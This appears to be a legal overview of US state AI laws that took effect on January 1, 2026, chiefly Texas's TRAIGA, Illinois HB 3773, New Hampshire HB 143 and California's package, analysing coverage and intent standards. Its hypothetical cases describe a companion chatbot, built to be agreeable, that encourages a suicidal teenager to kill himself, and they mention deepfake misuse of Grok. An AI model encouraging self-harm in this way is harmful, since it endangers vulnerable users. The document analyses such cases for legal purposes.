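# State AI Laws Outside California That Took Effect on January 1, 2026

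## The laws that took effect on January 1, 2026, and California's package

On January 1, 2026, laws that regulate artificial intelligence (AI), directly or in passing, took effect in at least nine US states besides California. The broadest is the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), which forbids anyone to build or use an AI system for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. The most consequential for employers is Illinois House Bill 3773 (HB 3773), enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804*. It makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or to use AI in employment decisions without telling them. The remaining laws are narrower and deal with chatbots that talk to children, digital copies of a person's voice or face, political advertising,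 professional titles and personal data. A larger set of California laws took effect on or around the same day.

States have written most American AI law. *These 12 Major Tech Laws Take Effect in 2026* (Rumage, 2026) cites a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which found that 38 states adopted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025 alone. Indiana passed its privacy act in 2023, Illinois its employment amendment in 2024 and Texas its AI act in 2025, and all three took effect on January 1, 2026. The states did not coordinate this date. Legislatures often set a law's start months or years after the governor signs it, to give companies time to prepare, and January 1 is a convenient choice.

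### Three kinds of law

TRAIGA, a statute written for AI, adds a subtitle to the Texas Business and Commerce Code with its own definition of an AI system, prohibitions and enforcement procedure. It also creates a regulatory sandbox, a program in which the state suspends some licensing rules so that companies can test AI systems. An approved company may test a system for up to 36 months, or longer if the state finds good cause, and must report every quarter. The state cannot waive TRAIGA's own prohibitions for these companies. The law also creates the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, whose seven members study AI, advise the legislature and train public bodies. The council cannot make binding rules, so nobody in Texas can fill in TRAIGA's details the way a regulator would.

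HB 3773 instead extends a decades-old law to AI. The Illinois Human Rights Act already forbade employers to discriminate in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The amendment adds a page of text, with two definitions and one subdivision on AI. It relies on the act's existing list of protected classes (the groups that civil rights law shields from discrimination), its definition of an employer, and the agency that takes complaints. Texas had to create most of its own legal framework.

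New Hampshire's HB 143 does something similar with criminal law. Its final version, in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB143 (2025) Detail* (2025), extends the offense of endangering a child to AI chatbot operators who intend the chatbot's messages to push a child toward sexual conduct, drugs, self-harm or violence. It also adds civil liability for the same conduct. Nevada's AB 73 adds disclosure rules for synthetic media to the state's campaign law. Oregon's HB 2748 prohibits AI from using the titles of licensed nurses.

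The privacy acts of Indiana, Kentucky and Rhode Island are general laws that also apply to some uses of AI. They give residents rights over the personal data that companies hold, including a right to opt out of profiling that feeds into decisions such as whether to grant a loan or a lease. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, whether or not the software counts as AI. A company that searches only for "AI laws" could easily miss these three acts, although they may cover its credit model more directly than TRAIGA does.

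The categories show roughly where each law gets its force, but they overlap slightly. TRAIGA, for example, also amends two older Texas laws, one on biometric data and one on consumer privacy.

### How a state enforces such a law

In most of these states, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, enforces the law. The attorney general can sue a company for the state and ask the court for a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state, or an injunction, which is an order to stop. Before suing, the office may send a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information.

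Some laws give companies a cure period, which is time to fix a violation before they can be sued. Under TRAIGA, the attorney general must notify the company in writing, name the provisions at issue and wait 60 days. If the company corrects the violation in that time, documents the correction and changes its internal policies where necessary, the attorney general cannot sue. New Hampshire allows 90 days and requires that the company's assurances satisfy the attorney general. A cure period suits companies that break the law by mistake, but it also means that a first violation may go unpenalized if the company corrects it after being caught.

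The Illinois Department of Human Rights and Human Rights Commission enforce HB 3773, and workers may also bring cases in the state's circuit courts, according to the National Law Review's *New AI Laws Will Prompt Changes to How Companies Do Business* (2025). TRAIGA expressly rules out a private right of action, which allows injured people, and not only officials, to sue. The difference matters in practice because when only one office can enforce a law, enforcement depends on that office's budget and priorities.

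New Hampshire's law is unclear about who can sue. According to its title, the law creates a private right of action, and *Enacted AI Legislation*, a chart by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, accordingly lists one. The body of the act makes an operator liable to the child or parent for at least $1,000 per violation but gives the attorney general "the sole right of action". Courts ordinarily give the operative text more weight than the title, so the better reading is that families cannot sue under this law themselves.

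### The laws and their dates

The table lists the source for each start date. A dash means the source beside it identifies no enforcer. HB stands for House Bill, SB for Senate Bill and AB for Assembly Bill.

| State | Bill | Subject | Enforcer | Source for January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | HB 149 (TRAIGA) | Harmful purposes of AI systems; government use of AI; biometric data | Attorney general | Section 10 of the act |
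| Illinois | HB 3773 | Employers' use of AI | Department of Human Rights, Human Rights Commission, private suits | Section 99 of the act |
| New Hampshire | HB 143 | Chatbot messages that urge children toward harm | Attorney general; prosecutors for the criminal offense | Section 270:3 of the act |
| Montana | HB 513 | Digital copies of a person's voice or face | The person copied, or whoever holds the rights | Section 3 of the act |
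| Nevada | AB 73 | Synthetic media in political advertising | — | Mondaq |
| Oregon | HB 2748 | Use of nursing titles by AI | — | Miller Nash |
| Indiana | SB 5 (2023) | Consumer privacy, including profiling | Attorney general | Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* |
| Kentucky | HB 15 (2024) | Consumer privacy, including profiling | Attorney general | Orrick |
| Rhode Island | H 7787 and S 2500 (2024) | Consumer privacy, including profiling | Attorney general | Mondaq |

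The Montana Legislature's *HB 513* (2025) gives residents a property right in their name, voice and visual likeness, which they can license, transfer or leave to heirs. Anyone who knowingly publishes a realistic computer-generated copy of a person's voice or face for commercial use without consent is liable to that person. So is anyone who knowingly distributes a tool whose main purpose is to make such copies of a particular individual. The injured person can recover actual damages plus the profits from the unauthorized use, according to the *Montana* page of law firm Orrick's tracker.

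Nebraska appears on some lists of these laws but does not belong there. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (December 31, 2025) includes the Nebraska Data Privacy Act (LB 1074) among the laws starting in January 2026, and Mondaq also groups Nebraska with the new privacy states. Nebraska's legislature passed that act in 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025, so Orrick's entry appears to be a year late. A different Nebraska law did take effect on January 1, 2026, but it is more a children's privacy law than an AI law. Rumage describes it as a design code that protects minors online by restricting data collection and manipulative design.

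### How Texas passed TRAIGA

TRAIGA began in December 2024 as HB 1709, a longer bill that would have required companies to assess and manage risks in advance. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione, filed a much-reduced version as HB 149 in March 2025. The House passed it 146 to 3 on April 23. The Senate passed an amended version 31 to 0 on May 23, and the House accepted the changes 121 to 17 on May 30. The governor signed it on June 22, 2025 (Baker Botts, *AI Legal Watch*, 2026).

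The 146 to 3 vote was therefore on a different version of the bill from the one Texas enacted. House opposition grew between the two votes, but never enough to endanger it.

The act gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026, to put up an online form for consumer complaints, eight months after its prohibitions took effect.

### California's package

California's legislature covered the same subjects in many separate bills, and its regulators added their own rules. The table lists the main laws and rules, with dates mainly from Orrick and the Future of Privacy Forum.

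| Law | What it does | Start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Makes developers of the largest AI models publish safety information, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 243 | Makes operators of companion chatbots disclose that the chatbot is not human and keep a protocol for users who mention suicide | January 1, 2026; annual reports from July 1, 2027 |
| AB 2013 | Makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data | January 1, 2026 |
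| AB 316 | Bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | January 1, 2026 |
| AB 325 | Restricts shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data | January 1, 2026 |
| AB 489 | Stops AI products from implying that they hold a health care license | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 524 | Makes police disclose AI-written reports and keep the first draft | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 361 | Makes data brokers report whether they sold or shared data with developers of generative AI | January 1, 2026 |
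| AB 723 | Makes real estate agents disclose digitally altered pictures of a property | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 942 | Makes large providers of generative AI mark generated images, video and audio and offer a detection tool | August 2, 2026; online platforms from January 1, 2027; camera and phone makers from January 1, 2028 |
| Employment regulations | Apply existing anti-discrimination law to automated decisions about workers | October 1, 2025 |
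| Privacy regulations | Require notice and an opt-out when automated technology makes significant decisions about people | January 1, 2027; related risk assessment rules from January 1, 2026 |

SB 942 was originally due to take effect on January 1, 2026, and some guides written just before then, including the National Law Review's, still gave that date. A later bill, AB 853, had already moved the start to August 2, 2026, and added the duties for platforms and device makers. Orrick lists January 1, 2026, as the effective date of AB 489, while the Future of Privacy Forum lists January 1, 2027. Orrick's date is very likely right, because the legislature passed AB 489 in 2025 and a California statute normally takes effect on the January 1 after its passage unless its text sets another date.

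In 2026, after the package took effect, California's legislature amended the companion chatbot law through SB 1119, which adds risk assessments and independent audits for child safety. According to Orrick, the changes take effect on July 1, 2027.

California's laws require more than Texas's of companies that have done nothing wrong. Most of the laws in California's package require companies to routinely publish, disclose, report or label something. Texas's TRAIGA mainly prohibits companies from pursuing certain purposes, so a private company with no such purpose has few new duties there, apart from a disclosure duty in health care. Illinois falls in between because HB 3773 bans discriminatory results and also requires notice.

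### Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect

Guides to the 2026 laws often include Colorado as a tenth state. Its AI Act (SB 24-205), which the governor signed in May 2024, was one of the first broad state laws on AI. It would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination in areas such as employment, housing and credit. In an August 2025 special session, the legislature passed SB 25B-004, which moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. According to the law firm Miller Nash, the governor signed the bill on August 28, and the delay was meant to leave time for further negotiation.

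The negotiation ended in a different law, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the new deadline. By then the 2024 act had drawn a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The opening section of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) directs the state to "repeal and reenact, with amendments" the part of the code that held the old act. In legislative drafting, that phrase means that new text replaces the old, so Colorado both repealed and replaced its AI Act. Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that the 2024 version will never take effect.

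Colorado's successor to its 2024 AI act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about a person, such as a job, a loan or a lease. According to Orrick, its duties include notice before the technology is used, and an explanation with a chance of human review after an adverse decision. Morrison Foerster calls it a lighter-touch regime than the 2024 act. Until it takes effect, Colorado has no general AI statute in force comparable to TRAIGA, and any comparison that counts the 2024 act among the laws of 2026 is out of date.

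## Which systems, people and companies each law covers

Texas and Illinois define artificial intelligence in almost the same words, and their definitions cover most software that learns from data. California's SB 53 starts with a similar definition but covers only a few very large models. Whether a law applies also depends on what a company does with a system, where it does business and, under some of the laws, the company's size.

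| Law | Systems | Who must comply | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIGA | Any machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs | Developers and deployers with a link to Texas; government bodies | None |
| HB 3773 | The same kind of system, in decisions about workers | Employers | Usually one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks |
| SB 53 | General-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Developers of those models | None for basic duties; over $500 million in yearly revenue for the heaviest |
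| California employment regulations | Any computational process that makes or facilitates a decision about an employment benefit | Employers and their agents | Five employees |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Operators with users in California | None |

### What counts as AI

TRAIGA covers any machine-based system that "infers from the inputs the system receives how to generate outputs" (Texas Business and Commerce Code, section 551.001). The outputs include content, decisions, predictions and recommendations. They must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, a requirement that nearly any output meets.

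Illinois's HB 3773 uses nearly the same test, whether a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and gives the same four examples. Both states closely followed a definition that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2023.

Illinois adds that AI "includes generative artificial intelligence". The state separately defines generative AI as an automated system that responds to human prompts and "can produce outputs that simulate human-produced content", such as essays, images or video. Texas has no such clause and has little need for one, because its list of outputs already includes content. The Illinois clause mainly blocks the argument that HB 3773 covers only specialized hiring software. A manager who asks a general-purpose chatbot which of two employees to promote is using AI under the act.

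Coverage depends largely on the word "infers", which neither legislature defined. On an ordinary reading, a system infers when it works out how to turn inputs into outputs, usually from patterns in training data, while a conventional program follows steps that a person wrote. Some software has features of both, such as a credit formula that runs as fixed arithmetic but uses weights from a statistical analysis of past borrowers.

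The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) thinks the Texas definition likely includes grammar checkers, recommendation algorithms and business automation. The first two are plausible. "Business automation" seems too wide, since much of it only moves data by fixed rules, but TRAIGA does instruct courts to construe the act broadly.

California's employment regulations mostly avoid this problem. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers any "computational process" that makes or facilitates a decision about an employment benefit, such as hiring or promotion. The process may use AI or just plain algorithms or statistics.

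### SB 53's two thresholds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the limit by splitting its training into stages.

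A "large frontier developer" must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a parent company cannot avoid the threshold by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue. The act's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and its civil penalty apply only to these large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum chart defines large frontier developers by computing power alone, which would wrongly include a research company with a huge model and little revenue.

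Late amendments narrowed the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they excluded foundation models below the computing threshold and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them.

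### Texas's reach and its four roles

Section 551.002 applies TRAIGA to anyone who promotes, advertises or conducts business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texas residents use, or develops or deploys an AI system in Texas. A software company in Ohio or France with a single Texas customer meets the test. SB 53 has no comparable clause. It defines a frontier developer without mentioning California, so whether it applies to a foreign laboratory would depend on the general limits of state power.

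A *developer* under TRAIGA is a person who develops an AI system that someone offers, sells, leases, gives or otherwise provides in Texas, even for free. A *deployer* is a person who deploys a system for use in Texas. The act does not define "deploy", but the word naturally covers both a company that offers a chatbot to customers and one that uses a vendor's software on its own staff. A company that builds and runs a system is both a developer and a deployer.

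A *consumer* is a Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context. The definition expressly excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context, so a Texan is a consumer when asking a city chatbot about trash collection but not when applying for a job.

TRAIGA still protects workers from intentional discrimination despite this exclusion, because that ban covers any "protected class" and does not mention consumers. Norton Rose Fulbright's summary of developers and deployers as anyone whose AI system "could interact with Texas consumers" is therefore too narrow. A company that sells hiring software in Texas is a developer even if no consumer ever interacts with it.

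The exclusion could still hurt workers in practice. TRAIGA provides an online form for consumer complaints and authorizes the attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand after receiving a complaint through it. A rejected job applicant is arguably not a consumer and may have no clear right to file a complaint.

A *governmental entity* is any administrative unit of the state or of a political subdivision, such as a city or county, that exercises governmental functions. TRAIGA's limits on social scoring and biometric identification apply to these entities.

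### Who is exempt in Texas

Hospital districts and public universities are not governmental entities under TRAIGA, so its limits on social scoring and biometric identification do not cover them. The bans that apply to any "person" probably still do, because Texas's general rules for interpreting statutes define that word to include government bodies.

It is less clear whether hospital districts and universities must tell consumers about AI. The section that requires this of public bodies refers to a "governmental agency", a term the act never defines. Norton Rose Fulbright assumes that hospital districts and universities are also exempt from this section. The legislature probably meant this, but a court could decide that the different wording has a different meaning. A hospital district that treats patients must still disclose AI under the separate rule for health care providers.

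Only the discrimination ban has special rules for insurers and banks. The ban does not apply to an insurer "for purposes of providing insurance services" if other statutes already regulate its unfair practices, and the developer of an AI system that an insurer uses can claim the same exemption. The exemption therefore covers an insurer's pricing model but not its hiring software.

TRAIGA treats a federally insured bank as complying with the ban as long as the bank obeys all federal and state banking laws. This is technically not an exemption, and a bank that breaks a banking law loses the protection. The protection isn't limited to banking services, so as written it also covers a bank's hiring software.

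### Employers in Illinois

The Illinois Human Rights Act defines employers to include anyone with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 or more weeks of the current or previous calendar year. A Texas company with one remote worker in Chicago can qualify. The 20-week minimum does not apply to complaints about disability, pregnancy or sexual harassment. Public bodies and companies with public contracts are employers regardless of size. Religious organizations have a limited exemption when they hire people of a particular religion for their own work.

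HB 3773 is unclear about whether it covers job applicants. It regulates AI in "recruitment" and "hiring" but refers to effects on, and notice to, an "employee". The act's definition of that word mentions applicants for apprenticeships but not applicants for ordinary jobs. Leaving them out would make little sense, because the people an employer recruits are rarely its employees yet. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2026), draft rules from May, would have required notice to "prospective employees" as well.

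The department had withdrawn the draft by June 8. Law firm Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that employers' duties under the statute remain in force. The draft is not binding, but it is still useful evidence of how the department interprets the statute.

### Four test cases

Suppose a shop manager writes a spreadsheet that gives applicants two points for each year of experience and rejects everyone with fewer than ten points. The Texas and Illinois laws probably do not cover it as AI, because the manager wrote the rule and the software infers nothing. The Illinois draft excluded spreadsheet software unless an employer uses it to infer outputs.

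California's employment regulations, by contrast, exclude spreadsheets only if they "do not make a decision regarding an employment benefit". This spreadsheet rejects people, so the regulations apply if the shop has at least five employees. It would be exempt if it only gave the manager a list of scores to consider.

Illinois's HB 3773 forbids an employer to use AI with a discriminatory effect "or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". Read literally, the zip code ban applies even when no AI is involved, so an employer could violate it with a simple spreadsheet.

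A résumé-ranking tool that learned from past hires is AI under both Texas and Illinois law. Texas's ban on intentional discrimination covers both the vendor, as developer, and the employer, as deployer. Illinois's AI clause addresses only employers. The state's draft rules would have extended it to agents who "exercise control over the employer's actions" in hiring, but that might not include a vendor that only licenses software. California's regulations go further, treating anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, such as screening applicants, as an employer.

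HB 3773 may not cover a simpler tool that searches résumés for keywords, even if the department wants it to, because the Illinois statute requires inference. California's definition of an automated-decision system covers plain algorithms, and the state lists résumé screening "for particular terms or patterns" as an example. Illinois's draft included the same item in its list of AI uses that generally require notice.

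Suppose a ten-person startup in Denver adapts another company's model into a companion chatbot with users in every state. Texas's TRAIGA applies because Texans use the chatbot, and the law has no exemption for small companies. New Hampshire's child-endangerment law could also apply if the startup intends the chatbot to push children toward harm.

In California, the startup must follow the companion chatbot law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, and it sets no minimum size for operators. A bot used only for customer service would be exempt. AB 2013, the training data law, may also apply because it covers substantial modifications of generative AI systems as well as new systems.

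SB 53 does not cover the startup, even if its chatbot runs on a frontier model. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power, and the startup only adapted someone else's model. HB 3773 would apply to the startup only as an employer, if it had an employee in Illinois and used AI in decisions about its own workers.

SB 53 applies to a frontier laboratory's newest model if the model crosses the computing threshold, and the full set of duties applies if the laboratory also crosses the revenue threshold. Coverage can begin before release, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. TRAIGA also applies once the laboratory provides the model in Texas, but the attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. HB 3773 covers an Illinois employer that uses the model to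 choose between job candidates, but not the laboratory as its developer.

### Broad definitions with few duties, or narrow ones with many

A broad definition suits TRAIGA because the act requires little of most companies. It also prevents sellers from avoiding the act by calling their products "analytics". A computing threshold would make little sense for a ban on encouraging suicide, since small models can do that too. But the broad definition also creates uncertainty. Norton Rose Fulbright suggests that companies write AI policies, set up internal reviews and track their systems' inputs and outputs, which is a lot of work for a firm that only uses AI to check grammar.

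SB 53 has a better reason to be narrow because it requires costly reports. The California Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a developer can usually tell in advance whether it will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Regulators cannot change the threshold themselves, so the law could lag behind the technology.

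HB 3773 defines AI broadly and imposes real duties, but only for certain types of decisions, so it covers even very small employers. The Illinois Department of Human Rights acknowledged that its draft rules would apply to all small businesses in the state, though it did not expect substantial costs. For discrimination, limiting a law by type of decision seems better than limiting it by model size, because a biased hiring tool does the same harm however much computing power went into it. California's employment regulations have the better definition for a similar reason, since an applicant loses the job whether a learned model or a fixed formula makes the decision.

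## Bans on harmful purposes, and what counts as intent

Section 552.052 of TRAIGA covers encouraging people to hurt themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. Section 552.055 covers impairing constitutional rights. Section 552.057 covers sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people), child sexual abuse material, and sexual chat in which software imitates a child. All of these bans depend on the developer's or deployer's intent, so a company whose product causes one of these harms by accident has probably not violated them.

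### Three standards of intent

The bans use three different phrases for intent. The table ranks them by how hard a violation would be to prove, hardest first.

| Ban | Words in the act | What the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Impairing constitutional rights (552.055) | "sole intent" | Impairing an existing constitutional right was the system's only purpose |
| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse images (552.057(1)) | "sole intent" | Making or distributing illegal images was the system's only purpose |
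| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime (552.052) | "intentionally aims" | Encouragement was a purpose, though perhaps one of several |
| Sexual text chat that imitates a child (552.057(2)) | "intentionally develop or distribute" | The company probably has to have meant the system to hold such conversations |

The Texas Legislature defined none of these phrases, and other Texas law has two definitions of intent. Under the state's criminal code, people intend a result when it is their conscious objective. If they are only aware that it is reasonably certain to follow, they have knowledge, a lesser mental state. Texas courts use a looser definition in civil injury cases, where people also intend a result if they believe it is substantially certain to follow. TRAIGA is a civil statute, so the attorney general could argue for the looser definition. But the verb "aims" in section 552.052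 suggests the stricter one, because people do not normally aim at side effects.

Section 552.052 forbids developing or deploying a system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" the harmful conduct. A manner cannot have an aim, so the phrase most likely refers to the aim of whoever built or ran the system. The attorney general could argue that a court should instead judge the manner by how the product works, but that reading would leave the word "intentionally" with little meaning.

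The same section is broad in other ways. It applies even if nobody is hurt, so the state could act against a chatbot designed to talk users into self-harm before any user harmed themselves. Because only self-harm must be "physical", harm to another person could include ruining their finances. The section also sets no minimum seriousness for "criminal activity", so it covers a system designed to encourage shoplifting.

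In the ban on imitating a child, "intentionally" could apply only to developing or distributing the system, or also to the sexual conversations. A court would probably choose the second reading, because nobody distributes a chatbot by accident and the first would therefore exclude almost nothing. Even so, intent is easier to prove here than under the other bans. Someone usually has to write a chatbot's character, and a description that combines an age of 15 with a sexual personality would be strong evidence of intent. The ban covers only "text-based conversations", so a purely voice-based chatbot probably falls outside it.

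### How effects dropped out of the bill

Earlier versions of TRAIGA relied less on intent. An October 2024 draft, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, banned manipulation that had "the objective or the effect" of distorting a person's behavior in a harmful way. The technique still had to be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", but the harm could be unintended. The draft's deepfake ban covered any system "capable of producing" illegal images, which would have included many ordinary image generators.

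By spring 2025 the deepfake ban required sole intent. According to the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency's *Bill Analysis*, the committee's version required courts to determine that intent by considering a system's marketing materials or terms of use. The enacted text omits this instruction, though a judge may consider such documents anyway. The omission might help the state, because terms of use commonly forbid illegal images and defendants would have cited those terms.

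The committee's version also banned political viewpoint discrimination, and that ban required only "intent". It would have stopped online services from using AI to intentionally block or demonetize people for their political speech, unless the speech broke the service's published terms. In the bill the House passed, a ban on using AI to infringe constitutional rights took its place and required "sole intent", according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

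The Senate then narrowed the ban on imitating a child. The House version covered systems "capable of engaging" in sexual chat while posing as a child. A Texas Legislature substitute from May 2025 changed this to a system that "engages in" such chat. Under the House's wording, a developer could have violated the ban because a determined user might get a general-purpose chatbot to play that role.

At least one part of the earlier approach survived in TRAIGA, which presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter" even though none of its bans on harmful purposes requires care. The presumption made sense in the 2024 draft because it rewarded companies that met a set of duties for high-risk systems. The legislature dropped those duties but kept the presumption, which does little in a case about intent, since a claim that a company deliberately encouraged suicide doesn't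 depend on whether the company was careless.

### Sole intent and general-purpose models

Developers build general-purpose models to answer questions, write code, translate and draw. To prove sole intent, the state would have to show that a developer built its model only to make illegal images or impair constitutional rights. One genuine lawful purpose defeats the claim, however many illegal images the model produces. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that section 552.055 does not forbid a company to intend the harm, as long as the harm is not its only reason for making or adopting the system.

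*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports criticism of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok for letting users make deepfake pornography from photographs, including photographs of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation, while Texas had taken no action against Musk as of October 2026. Whatever the reason, section 552.057(1) would have been a poor basis for a case, because Grok plainly has other uses.

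The ban fits single-purpose products better, such as an app that only undresses people in photographs. A court would probably reject a claim that the maker's sole intent was to earn money, since this confuses intent with motive and would exempt every commercial product. The maker's better defense is that the app was for pictures of consenting adults, because the Texas deepfake offense depends on a lack of consent. The clearest violation would be training a model on child sexual abuse material and sharing the model so that people can make more. Anyone who did this would very likely have committed serious crimes already, so the civil ban adds little.

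Section 552.055 is harder still to violate. The US Constitution mostly restricts governments, so a private company that deletes political posts does not usually infringe anyone's constitutional rights, and the section expressly creates no new rights. Its realistic targets are public bodies and their contractors, which can nearly always cite another purpose. A police department that uses AI to track protesters would cite public safety, and the state would have to prove that public safety played no part.

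### A companion chatbot and a suicidal teenager

Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot in Texas, New Hampshire and California. A 16-year-old tells it that he wants to die. Over several weeks the chatbot agrees that his life is hopeless, and one night it encourages him to kill himself. The company never wanted this and its terms of use forbid it, but it trained the chatbot to be agreeable because that keeps people talking.

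This resembles the allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a California family filed in August 2025 after their son's death. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, none of which requires proof that OpenAI wanted the death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot directed the teenager more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

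**Texas.** The chatbot's messages are encouragement in the ordinary sense, but section 552.052 depends on what the company intended. The company intended to prolong conversations, and the encouragement was a side effect, so on these facts it did not violate the section. Other Texas laws might apply. The state's October 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges breaches of consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

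The company would, however, have aimed to encourage self-harm if it had instructed the chatbot to validate suicidal plans, perhaps to make a "dark" character more convincing. The section forbids that aim even if the company hoped that nobody would act on the encouragement.

New Hampshire's *House Bill 143* (2025) covers this kind of product and message, but it is even harder to apply because an operator commits the offense only if it "knows at the time that they direct the communication to the child" that the message "is made with the intent" to encourage self-harm or another listed act.

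Usually nobody at the company knows about a chatbot's message when it goes out, because software writes it and no employee is watching. The message must also encourage the child to act "imminently". Weeks of hopeless conversation would not meet that requirement, although the last night's messages might. The company in this example has almost certainly not violated the law.

HB 143 does not specify whose intent matters. The most natural reading is that it means the operator's, but the words could include a third party's. Some companion services let users create characters for others to talk to. If a user designed a character to push teenagers toward self-harm and the operator knowingly kept offering it, a prosecutor could argue that the operator knew of the creator's intent. That reading would make New Hampshire's law broader than Texas's in one respect, since TRAIGA protects a defendant when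 "another person uses" its system in a prohibited way. The New Hampshire operator might still rely on an exemption for certain online services that provide content "created by or supplied on behalf of another person". It is unclear whether that phrase covers a message that the operator's own model generates from a user's character description.

Two other limits could exclude many companies from HB 143. The law covers services whose "sole purpose" is open-ended AI conversation, so a social network that adds a chatbot may fall outside it. It also exempts a chatbot that is "integral or incidental" to a video game, a film or a "similar interactive experience". A companion app could market itself as interactive fiction and claim this exemption. California's narrower equivalent exempts a video game's chatbot only if the bot sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually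 explicit conduct.

New Hampshire's older child endangerment offense may be a better tool. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Endangering Welfare of Child or Incompetent*, a person commits the offense by knowingly endangering a child, either by "purposely violating a duty of care" or by inducing the child to do something dangerous. Inducement requires neither an imminent act nor knowledge of a specific message's intent. Applying it to a company whose software did the inducing would be a stretch, but the wording does not rule it out. The state Senate had tried to use HB 143 to remove the "purposely" requirement for duty-of-care violations, according to Citizens Count's *HB 143 (2025)*, but the final bill dealt only with chatbots.

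California's SB 243 applies regardless of the company's aim. An operator may not let its companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, when they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

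A company with no protocol violates the law as soon as anyone uses the chatbot, even if no one is ever hurt. A company with a protocol has probably violated the law too if its chatbot never showed this teenager a crisis line, because the protocol must include that referral. The case is hardest if the chatbot showed the hotline number and then went on encouraging him. Because the law requires a protocol "for preventing" such content, a company with a serious protocol that failed once could argue that it complied, and a court would have to decide how good a protocol must be.

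SB 243 also requires an operator to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, it must do more:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI;
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

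SB 243's extra protections for minors depend on whether the operator knows the user's age, which the law does not require operators to check. A teenager who claims to be 20 may miss these protections but still gets the suicide protocol, which covers every user. The law also leaves other legal duties in place, so a family can bring a negligence claim alongside a claim under SB 243.

### Knowing about a danger and doing nothing

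Now suppose the company's safety staff had found similar conversations two months earlier, and managers postponed a fix because it would have shortened users' sessions. That delay is much more blameworthy, but it still does not automatically prove that the company aimed to encourage suicide.

Under the stricter definition of intent, the managers accepted a risk to keep people talking, which is recklessness or knowledge and falls short of intent. Under the looser definition, the state could argue that with millions of users, some harmful encouragement was substantially certain. Courts have generally been wary of treating statistical certainty as intent, since a carmaker also knows that some buyers will die in its cars. The argument is stronger when the danger is specific. If the company knew that one character was encouraging a particular teenager to kill himself and left it running, a court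 could reasonably infer that the company intended the result.

So in Texas, a company's failure to correct a problem it knows about should count as evidence of intent, and that evidence should be stronger when the warning was more precise and the fix was easier. But TRAIGA includes an unusual defense, section 552.105(e), which bars liability if the defendant "discovers a violation" through testing, feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or certain other means. The section does not expressly require the defendant to fix the violation. If it is read literally, a parent's complaint could both prove that the company knew and protect it from liability.

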